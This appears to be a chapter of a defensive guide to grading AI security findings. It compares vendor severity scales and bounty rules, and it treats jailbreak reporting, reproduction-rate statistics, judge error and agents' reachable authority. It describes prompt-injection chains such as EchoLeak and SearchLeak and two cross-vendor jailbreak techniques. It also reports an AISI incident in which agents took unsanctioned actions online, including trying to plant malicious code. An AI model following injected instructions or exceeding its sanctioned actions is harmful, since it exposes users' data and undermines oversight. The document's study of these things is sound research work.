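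Red Hat, a software company that also supplies AI models, uses almost the same wording as Microsoft for its Critical and Important ratings, but it explicitly includes modifying or deleting other users' data and reserves Critical for flaws that are easy to exploit. Moderate covers attacks that overload a model and attacks that steal other users' data "from the model without authorization". The difference between such theft and reading other users' data, which can be Critical, is unclear, though Red Hat may mean data that the model absorbed in training. Its ratings don't depend on the current threat level, so they stay the same if somebody releases an attack tool. Red Hat classes harmful content that affects no data and no service as an "AI safety" issue, not a vulnerability.

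In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) announced a Google reward programme for flaws in the company's AI products. According to SecurityWeek, an attack that changes a victim's account or data earns up to $20,000 in a flagship product and up to $15,000 in a standard one. The theft of sensitive data earns up to $15,000 in either. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* adds that multipliers can raise the top payment to $30,000. For flagship products, Google therefore offers more for attacks that change an account or its data than for attacks that steal data, while Microsoft and Red Hat put both on the same level.

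Google's programmes exclude jailbreaks. An earlier version of its rules (Google, 2023) also excluded harmful uses of an AI product that were already possible with other tools. The jailbreak scales similarly give a score of zero when the attacker gains nothing new.

OpenAI (2026) covers third-party prompt injection in its safety programme, which accepts, and could reward, some reports that do not meet its criteria for a security vulnerability. For a report to qualify, an attacker's text must reliably hijack a victim's agent and make it leak sensitive information or do something harmful, and this must happen in at least half of attempts. OpenAI also considers other harmful actions by its agents if the harm is plausible and material.

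To make the differences easier to see, the table applies each company's published wording to the same finding and to two weaker versions of it. The finding is based on an example from Google's list, reported in OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*, in which an injection summarises all of somebody's email and sends the summary to the attacker's account. The table assumes that a tester has shown this between two accounts of her own. Red Hat rates only the models it supplies, so its row is hypothetical.

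| Company | The summary goes out with no click | The victim must click a link first | The email only changes what the assistant says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Critical | Important | No severity rating; may be a content issue |
| Red Hat | Critical, if easy to exploit | Important | Safety issue, not a vulnerability |
| Google | Data theft, up to $15,000 | Data theft, up to $15,000 | May qualify if it helps with phishing |
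| OpenAI | In scope if it works at least half the time | In scope if it works at least half the time | Out of scope unless it leads to real harm |

All four sets of rules cover the theft, and none requires that a real person has already lost mail. They differ on whether a click matters and on whether the finding must be called a "vulnerability".

The right-hand column is the weakest part of all of them. A false summary that tells an accountant to pay an invoice into a new account is only output, but it could lose the company a lot of money. Whether the attacker has crossed a boundary depends on whether the vendor promises that the product will keep a sender's instructions out of its summaries. Few vendors promise anything so definite, so the tester has reason to write down the boundary she has in mind and let the vendor dispute it.

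### Two attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can search a worker's email, calendar and company files. Researchers have found several ways to make it send this material to an outsider. EchoLeak and SearchLeak are two severe examples, and neither has any known victims.

EchoLeak was discovered by Aim Security, whose co-founder Adir Gruss told Fortune (2025) that his team spent about three months working out how Copilot functioned. The attacker sends an innocent-looking email with hidden instructions. Copilot reads the email while going through the user's messages, follows the instructions and collects sensitive data from internal files, which then leaves the company. Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, describe how the attack chained several bypasses. It evaded Microsoft's classifier for catching injected prompts and got round a measure that removes links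 from Copilot's answers. The attacker needed only one email and no account in the victim's organisation.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Aim's researchers contacted Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025 and that Microsoft finished fixing it in May. The flaw became public on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Its CVSS severity score was 9.3 out of 10.

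The evidence on whether anyone exploited the flaw comes from Microsoft. exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the company's record, lists "No" for exploitation. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports Microsoft's statement that attackers did not access users' sensitive data. Reddy and Gujral's subtitle calls EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, which is fair in the sense that the researchers attacked a product in commercial use, but readers could easily take it to mean that someone had stolen a real company's data.

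Varonis, a data security company, published SearchLeak a year later. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a chain of three weaknesses that an attacker could set off with one link:

1. The link led to a genuine Microsoft page and carried text for Copilot's search box. Copilot treated this text as instructions, which told it to find an email and put the email's title into the web address of an image.
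2. Microsoft's software was meant to turn any image code in the answer into harmless text, but it did so only once the answer was complete. The browser had already requested the image by then.
3. The page accepted images only from approved sites, and Microsoft's search engine Bing was one of them. Bing's servers fetched the attacker's address on the browser's behalf and so delivered the title to him.

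Only the first weakness involves the language model. The other two are long-known types of web software flaw. Varonis says the attack needed all three, so Microsoft could stop it by fixing either web flaw, without making the model better at ignoring a stranger's instructions.

The published demonstration extracts the title of an email, which can be serious because titles often contain login codes. Varonis also lists salary data, earnings reports and acquisition plans as at risk. This is very likely correct, because Copilot shares its user's access, but it is an inference about what an attacker could reach, and a report should separate it from what the testers retrieved.

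Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the company's record of SearchLeak, also lists exploitation as "No" and says Microsoft has fully mitigated the flaw. Varonis doesn't discuss whether anyone else used the attack. ThaiCERT, Thailand's national response team, calls the work a research demonstration in its notice *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* and says it knows of no reports of active exploitation.

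Microsoft runs the service and is best placed to look for traces of an attack, but outsiders cannot check how thoroughly it looked. Victims might not have noticed much either, since according to Varonis they would have seen Copilot "thinking" for a moment and perhaps an odd answer. The evidence therefore shows only that there are no known victims. Both findings are confirmed vulnerabilities, but nobody has publicly shown that either led to an exposure.

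SearchLeak's severity is less certain than its existence. Microsoft rated SearchLeak Critical, although under its table, a flaw that requires a click should be Important. STAR Labs (2026) lists another Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw that also discloses information and requires user action. Microsoft rated that flaw Important, even though its CVSS entry includes a small loss of integrity (an attacker could alter something) and SearchLeak's includes none. Ease of exploitation may explain the difference, since the guideline allows for it, but the SearchLeak record includes no reason for the rating.

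SearchLeak has been rated medium, high and critical, without any dispute about what the attack did. Microsoft gave it a CVSS score of 6.5, which is medium, and The Next Web pointed out that this doesn't match the Critical label. CVEfeed's *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) shows a second analysis, from 8 June, that changed one entry, to score the attack as needing no user interaction. By the CVSS formula, this raises the score to 7.5, which is high.

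Microsoft's record also uses some optional CVSS fields that come close to an evidence grade. Microsoft rated confidence in the report as "confirmed" and the maturity of attack code as "unproven". It last revised the record on 4 June, so the second rating was out of date by 15 June, when Varonis published its method.

### Is a jailbreak a vulnerability at all?

Under the definition used here, a jailbreak is a confirmed vulnerability only if it crosses a boundary between parties. Some would disagree. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has passed reports of software flaws to vendors since 1988, has issued numbered notices for jailbreaks, as it does for other vulnerabilities.

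CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two techniques. In the first, the user asks the model to imagine a fictional scenario, then a second scenario inside it where no safeguards apply. In the second, the user asks how the model should not answer a request, then alternates between forbidden and ordinary questions. The first worked on eight companies' services and the second on seven, with almost identical wording each time. CERT/CC took this as a sign of a systemic weakness, though it considered the jailbreaks "of low severity on their own". A few months earlier, CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) had also described a single ChatGPT jailbreak as a vulnerability.

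DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, disagreed. It replied that the "system prompt" and "internal parameters" in the example were hallucinations, so no information had leaked, and that this was a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in the system's architecture. CERT/CC printed the reply in its notice, which lists DeepSeek among the affected services in one place and marks it "Not Affected" by the same jailbreak in another. The notice includes no statements from the other six vendors it lists.

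If DeepSeek was right about the hallucination, the finding was a potential jailbreak, because the attacker obtained nothing from behind any security boundary. The numbered notice was still useful for coordination, whether or not "vulnerability" is the best word for its subject. One prompt worked on eight companies' products, so all eight needed to be told, and CERT/CC already had a process for telling them.

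Google has explained its exclusion of jailbreaks in more detail than most companies. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives three reasons: jailbreaks usually affect only the user's own session, duplicates are hard to identify, and a model may have infinitely many jailbreaks. Only the first reason bears on whether a jailbreak is a security flaw. The other two concern the difficulty of running a reward scheme that pays whoever reports a problem first, and they would apply equally to a jailbreak that helped someone build a bomb. Google acknowledges in the same post that jailbreaks have "real, negative effects".

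Vendors sometimes respond similarly to reports of prompt injection, saying that the behaviour is a known limit of language models. TecnetOne describes one such dispute between Microsoft and John Russell, an engineer who reported four problems in Copilot. According to HackingPassion, these included a leaked system prompt, a way round the restrictions on file uploads and the ability to run commands in Copilot's sandbox, an isolated space for running code. Microsoft closed the cases because the problems "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities". If these two accounts, both from security blogs, are accurate, Microsoft had a point, because running commands in their own sandbox gives attackers little unless they can get out of it or reach another customer's files.

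However, "limit of the model" fails as a general defence. Even if David C is right that prompt injection may never be fully fixed, a product that lets injected instructions send a user's mail to a stranger has a vulnerability. Microsoft treated EchoLeak and SearchLeak as vulnerabilities and repaired both, although prompt injection in general remained unsolved. Such repairs may not last long against new combinations. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* describes CoSnitch, another three-part chain that Varonis found in Copilot. Microsoft scored it at 8.8 and patched it.

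Some of these disputes are about where the boundary lies. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* reports a prompt injection hidden in a file's name. The vendor held that this was not a security issue because its "Workspace Trust" feature, which asks programmers whether they trust a folder before the editor gives it full powers, should prevent the attack. If a programmer has knowingly trusted everything in the folder, an attacker who put a file there has crossed no boundary. But people click through such questions, and few would expect their assistant to follow instructions in a file's name. The two sides could therefore agree on every observed fact and still grade the finding differently.

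The most important practical objection to excluding jailbreaks is that it leaves researchers with nowhere to report dangerous findings, as Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave argue in AI Frontiers. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to the company now called SpaceXAI, using the address its bounty programme gives for problems with models. His evidence included step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, but he received only an automated reply. They also tried Google's in-product reporting tools, which let users give an answer a thumbs-down but not describe the method used to get it. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounties for jailbreaks related to such weapons, but researchers must apply and sign agreements that stop them from publishing without the company's consent, even after a fix.

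Both authors work in the field that would benefit from their proposals, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, but their account is specific enough to take seriously. It shows that companies need a way to receive these reports, and they can provide one without calling every jailbreak a vulnerability. Anthropic set up a separate channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 after the suspension. It pays nothing, but anyone can use it without a confidentiality agreement, and researchers may tell other affected vendors and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. AI Frontiers proposes a similar channel for biological and chemical risks.

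Calling a finding a vulnerability can affect whether the researcher is legally protected. Companies often promise not to take legal action against people who report vulnerabilities in good faith. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that these promises may not clearly cover jailbreaks, because the companies' security programmes exclude them and probing for harmful output breaks the usage rules. As long as protection depends on the term "vulnerability", researchers have a good reason to apply it too broadly. Extending the legal promise to jailbreak reports would remove that reason without changing how the evidence is graded. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws directly into CERT/CC's process, though it will achieve little unless developers respond to the reports.

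## Reproduction rate: how often the behaviour occurs, and what that number means

A finding counts as a confirmed vulnerability only if other people can repeat the demonstration, but a language model will rarely give them the same result every time. An injected email may make an assistant forward a mailbox on one attempt and do nothing on the next. The reproduction rate is the share of attempts, under stated conditions, in which the reported behaviour occurs. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of it. The rate also describes a single attempt, so an attacker who can retry may have a much higher chance of success.

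### Why the same input works once and then fails

Much of the variation comes from sampling. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. Each token depends on the ones before it, so one unlikely word near the start can change the whole reply. If a model has a 97 per cent chance of opening with a refusal and nearly always continues as it began, it will answer a forbidden request about 3 times in 100. A tester who tries once will probably conclude that the safeguards work.

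In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested 100 malicious requests at different temperatures. The average success rate stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the rates for individual requests became far more varied.

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw but not all of the variation. Servers process many users' requests together, which can cause small rounding differences that change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen. Service failures can also change the measured rate. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) describes 400 runs in which AI agents attacked the same vulnerable system. The test software didn't retry when Claude's servers were overloaded, so Claude's measured completion rate was lower than it would have been without the overloads.

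Sometimes a different model answers than the one being tested. Anthropic mentions safety classifiers that make Claude Opus 5 fall back to the older Opus 4.8, so a tester may record a reply from Opus 4.8 as the behaviour of Opus 5.

An assistant's context also changes, since a mailbox holds different messages each day and a web search returns different pages. Developers update models and filters too, often without telling anyone outside the company. For example, Anthropic added a new classifier to Fable 5, so any rate measured for Amazon's technique in mid-June 2026 no longer applied by July. When a vendor cannot reproduce a finding, as happened with Uzonyi's report about ChatGPT, the flaw may never have existed, or the system or its context may have changed since.

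### What to fix before counting

A tester should hold the following conditions constant and write them down. Several of them have changed measured rates by a large factor.

- The model version, the date and the product. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time.
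- The settings, including temperature and whether the model reasons at length before it answers. In Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Opus 5 (the document in which a developer publishes a model's test results), this reasoning cut the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 in coding from 17.4 to 7.0 per cent, but in web browsing the rate was higher with reasoning, at 31.5 per cent against 17.8.
- The system prompt, the tools and their permissions, and the filters in operation. Browser attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded in 29.7 per cent of attempts without extra safeguards and in none with Anthropic's strongest set.
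- The exact input. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes a test of an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time, and the strongest one that the testers designed for this model succeeded 81 per cent of the time.
- The starting state, such as a fresh session and the same test mailbox.
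- The number of attempts, including any that ended in an error, and the rule for counting a success.

The choice of denominator can matter as much as any of these. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. Participants made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them for judging and succeeded 8,648 times, which is 3.2 per cent of attempts or 12.8 per cent of submissions. The paper calculates its rates from attempts, which is the better choice because people mostly submitted attacks they had already seen work.

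For the same reason, the attempt on which a tester discovered an attack shouldn't count towards its rate. If she tries 200 wordings and one works, she has picked it because it worked, and it may have worked by luck. She should keep that wording unchanged and start a new count. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the competition's successful attacks, and many failed on the same model where they had first succeeded. On the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again.

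A jailbreak test also needs a control. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, recommends testing a system both with and without the attack. If a model answers a forbidden request in 20% of attempts without the attack and 25% with it, the attack has raised the rate by only five percentage points.

### What a few attempts can establish

Suppose an attack works in 3 of 10 attempts. The observed rate is 30 per cent, but the true rate, which the tester would find if she could continue forever under the same conditions, may be quite different. A 95 per cent Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values:

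(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. For 3 in 10, the middle of the interval is 0.356 and it extends 0.248 either way, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 60 per cent. Intervals calculated like this contain the true rate about 95 times in 100. A simpler textbook formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable with few attempts. After no successes, for example, it gives a range of zero to zero.

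| Result | Observed rate | Plausible true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 10 | 30% | 11% to 60% |
| 30 in 100 | 30% | 22% to 40% |
| 5 in 10 | 50% | 24% to 76% |
| 50 in 100 | 50% | 40% to 60% |
| 9 in 10 | 90% | 60% to 98% |
| 0 in 20 | 0% | up to 14% |

The last row uses a one-sided bound because, after 20 failures, the only question is how high the rate could still be. If the true rate were r, the chance of 20 failures in a row would be (1 − r)²⁰. This falls to 5 per cent when r is about 14 per cent, so any higher rate is hard to reconcile with the result. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts approximates the bound, giving 15 per cent here. To bring the bound below 1 per cent, a tester needs 299 attempts without a success. A vendor who closes a case after five failed attempts has ruled out only rates above about 45 per cent.

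### Retries and uneven targets

If every attempt at an attack has the same chance p of working, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 2 per cent chance per attempt, an attacker who tries 100 times has about an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

Testers have measured how success rates change with repeated attempts. CAISI tested five hijacking tasks, including running a malicious script and sending a login code to a stranger. Repeating each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57 per cent to 80 per cent. Anthropic's card gives the chance that an attacker finds a successful injection within 1, 10 and 15 attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results for 1, 10 and 100 attempts from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. The table compares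 these results, and those for Opus 4.6, with the formula.

| Test | One attempt | Several attempts, by the formula | Several attempts, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five hijacking tasks (CAISI) | 57% | over 99.9% after 25 | 80% |
| Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 38% after 10, 99% after 100 | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface (VentureBeat) | 17.8% | over 99.9% after 200 | 78.6% after 200 |
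| GPT-5.6 Sol (Anthropic) | 3.1% | 38% after 15 | 20.0% after 15 |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 0.2% | 3% after 15 | 2.0% after 15 |

The formula gives too high a figure in every row, most likely because the single-attempt rate is an average over easy and hard targets. If an attack always works in one of 50 test scenarios and never works in the other 49, the average rate is 2 per cent, and the formula puts an attacker's chance against a given target at 87 per cent after 100 attempts. The actual chance is still 1 in 50, because retrying doesn't help where the attack never works. However, the average seriously understates the risk to the owner of the one weak system, where the first attempt will succeed.

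Opus 5's results contain a milder version of this. In tests where the model operated a computer, with reasoning on and no extra safeguards, 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded (0.54 per cent). All 15 were in a single scenario out of 14, where the rate was 7.5 per cent. In coding, the overall rate was almost the same, 0.56 per cent, but the successes occurred in 13 of 40 scenarios. A reader who saw only the two averages would think the risks were the same, but the computer-use result calls for fixing one weak spot and the coding result for a broader defence. CAISI recommends reporting each task's rate separately, partly because an innocuous email to a stranger and a stolen set of files do not deserve equal weight.

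Attempts can also depend on one another because attackers learn. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) counts how many submissions teams in a prompt-injection challenge made before their first success. The average was 89 against a text classifier and 506 against a language model acting as judge. For the classifier, the spread was 426, almost five times the average. If every submission had the same independent chance of success, the spread would be about equal to the average, so some teams clearly had much better methods than others. The averages also leave out teams that never succeeded, so they understate the typical effort.

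FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* uses "reliable" in a different sense, to describe universal jailbreaks, so the word refers to the breadth of requests a jailbreak works on. A jailbreak that always works on 80 requests out of 100 and never on the other 20 can get the same score as one that works 80 per cent of the time on each of the 100. The difference matters to an attacker who wants one particular answer, because repeating a failed request can help only with the second jailbreak. FAR.AI's prices, such as $24 to break Grok 4.5's safeguards in the cyber domain, also cover only finding a jailbreak, not using it repeatedly.

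### OpenAI's 50 per cent rule

OpenAI's safety bounty requires that an agent hijack be "reproducible at least 50% of the time", which saves a lot of work for the team that sorts incoming reports. If a hijack works half the time, an employee who tries it five times has a 97 per cent chance of seeing it succeed at least once. If it works 5 per cent of the time, she would need 59 attempts for a 95 per cent chance. The rule also makes fixes easier to check. If a hijack that used to work half the time fails five times in a row after a fix, that is good evidence that the fix worked. For the rarer hijack, she would need another 59 attempts to check the fix.

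The rule as published doesn't specify a number of attempts, and with few attempts, whether a hijack qualifies depends partly on chance. If a reporter makes ten attempts, a hijack with a true success rate of 40 per cent has a 37 per cent chance of working at least five times and so qualifying, while one with a true rate of 60 per cent has a 17 per cent chance of not qualifying. To put the whole Wilson interval above 50 per cent, the reporter needs 9 successes in 10, because 8 in 10 gives a lower end of 49 per cent.

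The threshold applies to one finished attack that somebody has chosen because it works, so it is less strict than published averages make it look. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that 3.77 per cent of indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in OpenAI's own tests, but that is an average over many attacks, most of which failed. The competition reruns suggest that a fair number of successful attacks would meet the threshold.

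The rule's weakness is that it ignores retries. Under the independence formula, a hijack that works 5 per cent of the time is more likely than not to succeed within 14 attempts, and one that works 10 per cent of the time has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding within 22. If each attempt is an email that the assistant reads automatically, the attacker can make 22 attempts in a minute at almost no cost. A flaw far below OpenAI's 50 per cent threshold can therefore be a practical means of attack, so the threshold would be a poor rule for deciding which flaws to fix. It is a reasonable rule for deciding which reports to pay for, and OpenAI's separate category for other harmful agent actions leaves some room for discretion.

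The usefulness of a low success rate to an attacker depends largely on whether anyone notices the failures. Anthropic points out that its test attackers get many attempts on a known target, whereas real attackers usually don't know the target's set-up and are more likely to be detected with each attempt. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, each failed attempt leads to detection with probability q, and detection ends the attack. The probability that a persistent attacker succeeds before being detected is then p ÷ (p + (1 − p)q). If p is 2 per cent and defenders notice 1 failure in 100, the attacker succeeds about 67 per cent of the time. If they notice 1 in 10, the attacker succeeds about 17 per cent of the time, although the AI model is no better at resisting the attack.

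Someone who jailbreaks a model on his own computer can keep trying without anyone else seeing the failures. If an attack needs a particular employee to click a link, the attacker may get only one chance, because a strange result would make her call the security team. The single-attempt rate is then the right measure. Between these cases, an attacker may get one chance per victim but have thousands of victims. If he sends one email to each of 1,000 people and the average success rate across their assistants is 2 per cent, he can expect about 20 successes. This holds even if the attempts are not independent, though the actual number may then vary more.

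Attacks that hide their own success also allow more retries. In the competition, a hijack generally counted only if the agent's final reply to the user gave no sign of it.

### When the judge is wrong

Testers usually rely on software to judge thousands of replies, and it makes mistakes. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) includes a test that sent unchanged harmful requests to a model repeatedly. When the software only looked for phrases typical of refusals, 100 per cent of the requests appeared to succeed eventually. This method counts a garbled reply as a success because it contains no such phrase. When a language model judged the replies, the figure was 50 per cent, and an informal reading by people gave 42 per cent.

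Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested how much the judging changes the results for three Claude models. Automated attacks used 7,826 harmful requests, and a fast scorer flagged the apparent successes. Five judge models from different companies then examined every flagged reply, and Franco counted a jailbreak only if at least four agreed. The panel confirmed 15.5 per cent of the flagged replies in one set of attacks on Opus 4.8 and 93.8 per cent in one set on Fable 5.1. Across all flagged replies, the strictest judge confirmed 20.0 per cent and the most lenient 66.5 per cent. The table gives the success rates under three counting rules, for the two types of attack that Franco ran in full against all three models.

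| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.4% | 4.5% | 9.9% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| All 5 | 1.4% | 0.8% | 4.1% |

The replies are the same in every row, but Opus 4.8's rate is more than seven times higher in the first row than in the last. Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every rule, so its place in the ranking is fairly secure. The order of the other two depends on the rule. The attacks on Fable 5.1 also used a different attacking model, which makes comparisons with it less certain.

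The success rate also depends on whether refusals are counted. Fable 5 gave a non-empty reply to only 56.1 per cent of these attempts, and Opus 4.8 to 91.0 per cent. The more effective of the two attacks succeeded in 5.0 per cent of all attempts on Fable 5 and 8.5 per cent on Opus 4.8. Among attempts that got a reply, the rates were 9.7 and 10.1 per cent. The rates for all attempts matter to an attacker, because an empty reply is also a failure for him. The rates among replies are more useful to a developer who wants to know whether the model has become harder to mislead or simply refuses more often.

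If a tester knows how often the judge errs, she can correct for it, much as epidemiologists correct for an imperfect diagnostic test:

true rate = (flagged rate − f) ÷ (s − f)

Here s is the share of real successes that the judge flags, and f is the share of failures that it wrongly flags. If a judge has s = 90 per cent and f = 5 per cent, and an attack really works 2 per cent of the time, then 1,000 attempts produce 20 successes, of which the judge flags 18. It also flags 49 of the 980 failures. The reported rate is therefore 6.7 per cent, over three times the true rate, which the formula recovers: (0.067 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02. If the flagged rate is no higher than f, the judge provides no evidence that the attack works at all.

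False alarms distort results even more when a tester counts an attack as successful if any one of many attempts succeeds. A judge that wrongly marks 1 in 100 failed attempts as a success will produce at least one false success in 63 per cent of sets of 100 failed attempts.

To estimate s and f, people have to read a random sample of both flagged and unflagged replies. Franco's panel saw only flagged ones, so it could remove false successes but not find missed ones, which makes the rates lower bounds. Readers need the whole reply, because about a fifth of the confirmed jailbreaks in a small sample opened with something like a refusal and then supplied the forbidden material. MLCommons also advises checking the judge separately on each family of attacks, since a good average can hide one family that the judge consistently gets wrong.

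For agents, it is often better to check for the harmful action with a program. Ordinary software can determine with very few errors whether, for example, an email left the test account. Dziemian and colleagues used a program to check whether the agent had performed the harmful action, and in most scenarios used a model only to assess what the agent then told the user.

### Ten runs out of 122

The same arithmetic applies to harmful behaviour that no attacker caused. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the live internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

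The behaviour occurred in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2 per cent, with a Wilson interval of about 4.5 to 14 per cent. The run is the natural unit to count because it is what AISI repeated. AISI also counted 19 separate actions, but dividing 19 by 122 would be a mistake, since one run could contain several actions and most of the 19 came from a single sustained line of activity.

The average again combines very different rates. Both actions involving GPT-5.6 Sol occurred in one of its 35 runs, so the other nine runs with such actions were among Mythos 5's 43. That gives a rate of 21 per cent for Mythos 5 (interval about 11 to 35 per cent) and 3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol (about 0.5 to 15 per cent). The other five models had no such runs in 44 combined. The 8 per cent average depends on how many runs AISI happened to give each model, and may not be close to any model's true rate.

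These intervals are probably too narrow, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and instructions for using its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI had also misconfigured the task in some runs, so the agent wrongly believed it could not solve the challenge within the rules. Internet access was open and the developers' cyber classifiers were off. The result is good evidence that these models can behave this way, but AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

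### Low rates and single leaks

A behaviour that occurs rarely can still be a confirmed vulnerability. If a tester uses one of her accounts to try to read a private message in another, and succeeds in 3 of 100 attempts, she has shown that an attacker can cross the boundary between accounts. The success rate and how easily an attacker can retry both affect how urgent the repair is.

Failure to reproduce a leak is also weak evidence that it never happened. Twenty failed attempts are compatible with a true rate of up to 14 per cent, even if nothing has changed since the original event. If the leak depended on a server fault that lasted ten minutes, or on a filter that the vendor has since replaced, an investigator would learn almost nothing about it from 10,000 failed attempts this week. She would learn more from the application's records of what it retrieved and sent on the day in question.

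## Reachable authority: what a hijacked system can do

A model's reachable authority is everything it can cause once an attacker controls it, either directly or through the tools, accounts and systems that act on its output. This limits how severe a hijack can be. The reproduction rate affects how likely an attacker is to reach that limit, but doesn't change the limit.

### Permission and authority

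The idea is older than language models. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* distinguishes a program's permissions, which cover what it may do to the things it can access directly, from its authority, which also includes the effects it can cause through other programs. In their example, a program called Alice may read a file of account details and send messages to a program called Bob, which has no permission to read the file. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has the authority to read it, although neither program has broken a rule. An administrator who checked only Bob's permissions would miss this access.

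Bob's authority therefore depends partly on how Alice behaves, which nobody can predict in general, so Miller and Shapiro calculate bounds on it. The crudest bound assumes that every program might do anything its permissions allow. Bob definitely can't reach the file if no chain of permissions connects him to it, but the existence of a chain doesn't prove that he can. Somebody who knows how certain programs behave can calculate a tighter bound, for example if Alice is a short program that only ever sends Bob the first line of the file. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of permission, authority and these bounds.

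An injection can change how the model in an AI agent behaves, so an analyst should treat the model as a program that might do anything. The ordinary code around the model can narrow what a hijacked agent can do. For example, if a payment program refuses all sums above £10,000, an analyst can rely on that limit once somebody has checked that it works.

A list of the agent's permissions doesn't show what other systems do with its output. Suppose a coding assistant may only write files in one folder, but a build server automatically runs every program in that folder with the server's own passwords. The assistant then also has the build server's authority. In the SearchLeak attack, Copilot needed no permission to contact the attacker, because a browser and Bing's servers delivered the data.

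Willison's *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes a case in which the other program was also an AI agent. The security firm PromptArmor attacked Antigravity, Google's programming environment, through an online integration guide with malicious instructions hidden in one-pixel type. Google's Gemini model read the guide and collected credentials and code from the user's workspace. It then used a browser subagent, a helper that operates a web browser, to send the data to the attacker by visiting a malicious site.

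### The confused deputy

An attacker who hijacks an agent can use the authority that someone else gave the agent. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes an early case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) dates the discovery to 1977. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and choose the file that would receive its debugging output. The compiler also had special permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination, and the compiler overwrote the records with debugging output.

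Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user and the licence. The compiler could not indicate which one it was using when it opened a file. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until Tymshare added the licence, at which point, in Hardy's words, it "became wrong".

An assistant that obeys a poisoned email is in a similar position. It presents the user's credential and the mail server accepts it, even though the order came from a stranger. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised, and tells security teams to verify who an agent is acting for.

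Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants access to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, but could not give it one for the billing records because he had none. Miller and Shapiro illustrate the benefit with two Unix commands that can copy a file. The command "cp" receives two file names, so it needs the power to open any file the user might name. When the user runs "cat" with its input and output redirected, it receives two files that are already open and needs no other access.

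An agent that receives an invoice number and a password for the whole archive resembles "cp", while one that receives only the invoice resembles "cat". Semgrep recommends capabilities for AI agents. Capabilities can greatly reduce what a hijacked agent can reach, but they don't stop a model from following a stranger's instructions as if they were the user's. They also help less when the job needs broad access, such as searching an entire mailbox.

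### Tracing a path

To work out an agent's reachable authority, a tester can make five lists:

1. Every source of text that an outsider can influence, such as emails, web pages, file names, the results of tools and notes saved from earlier sessions.
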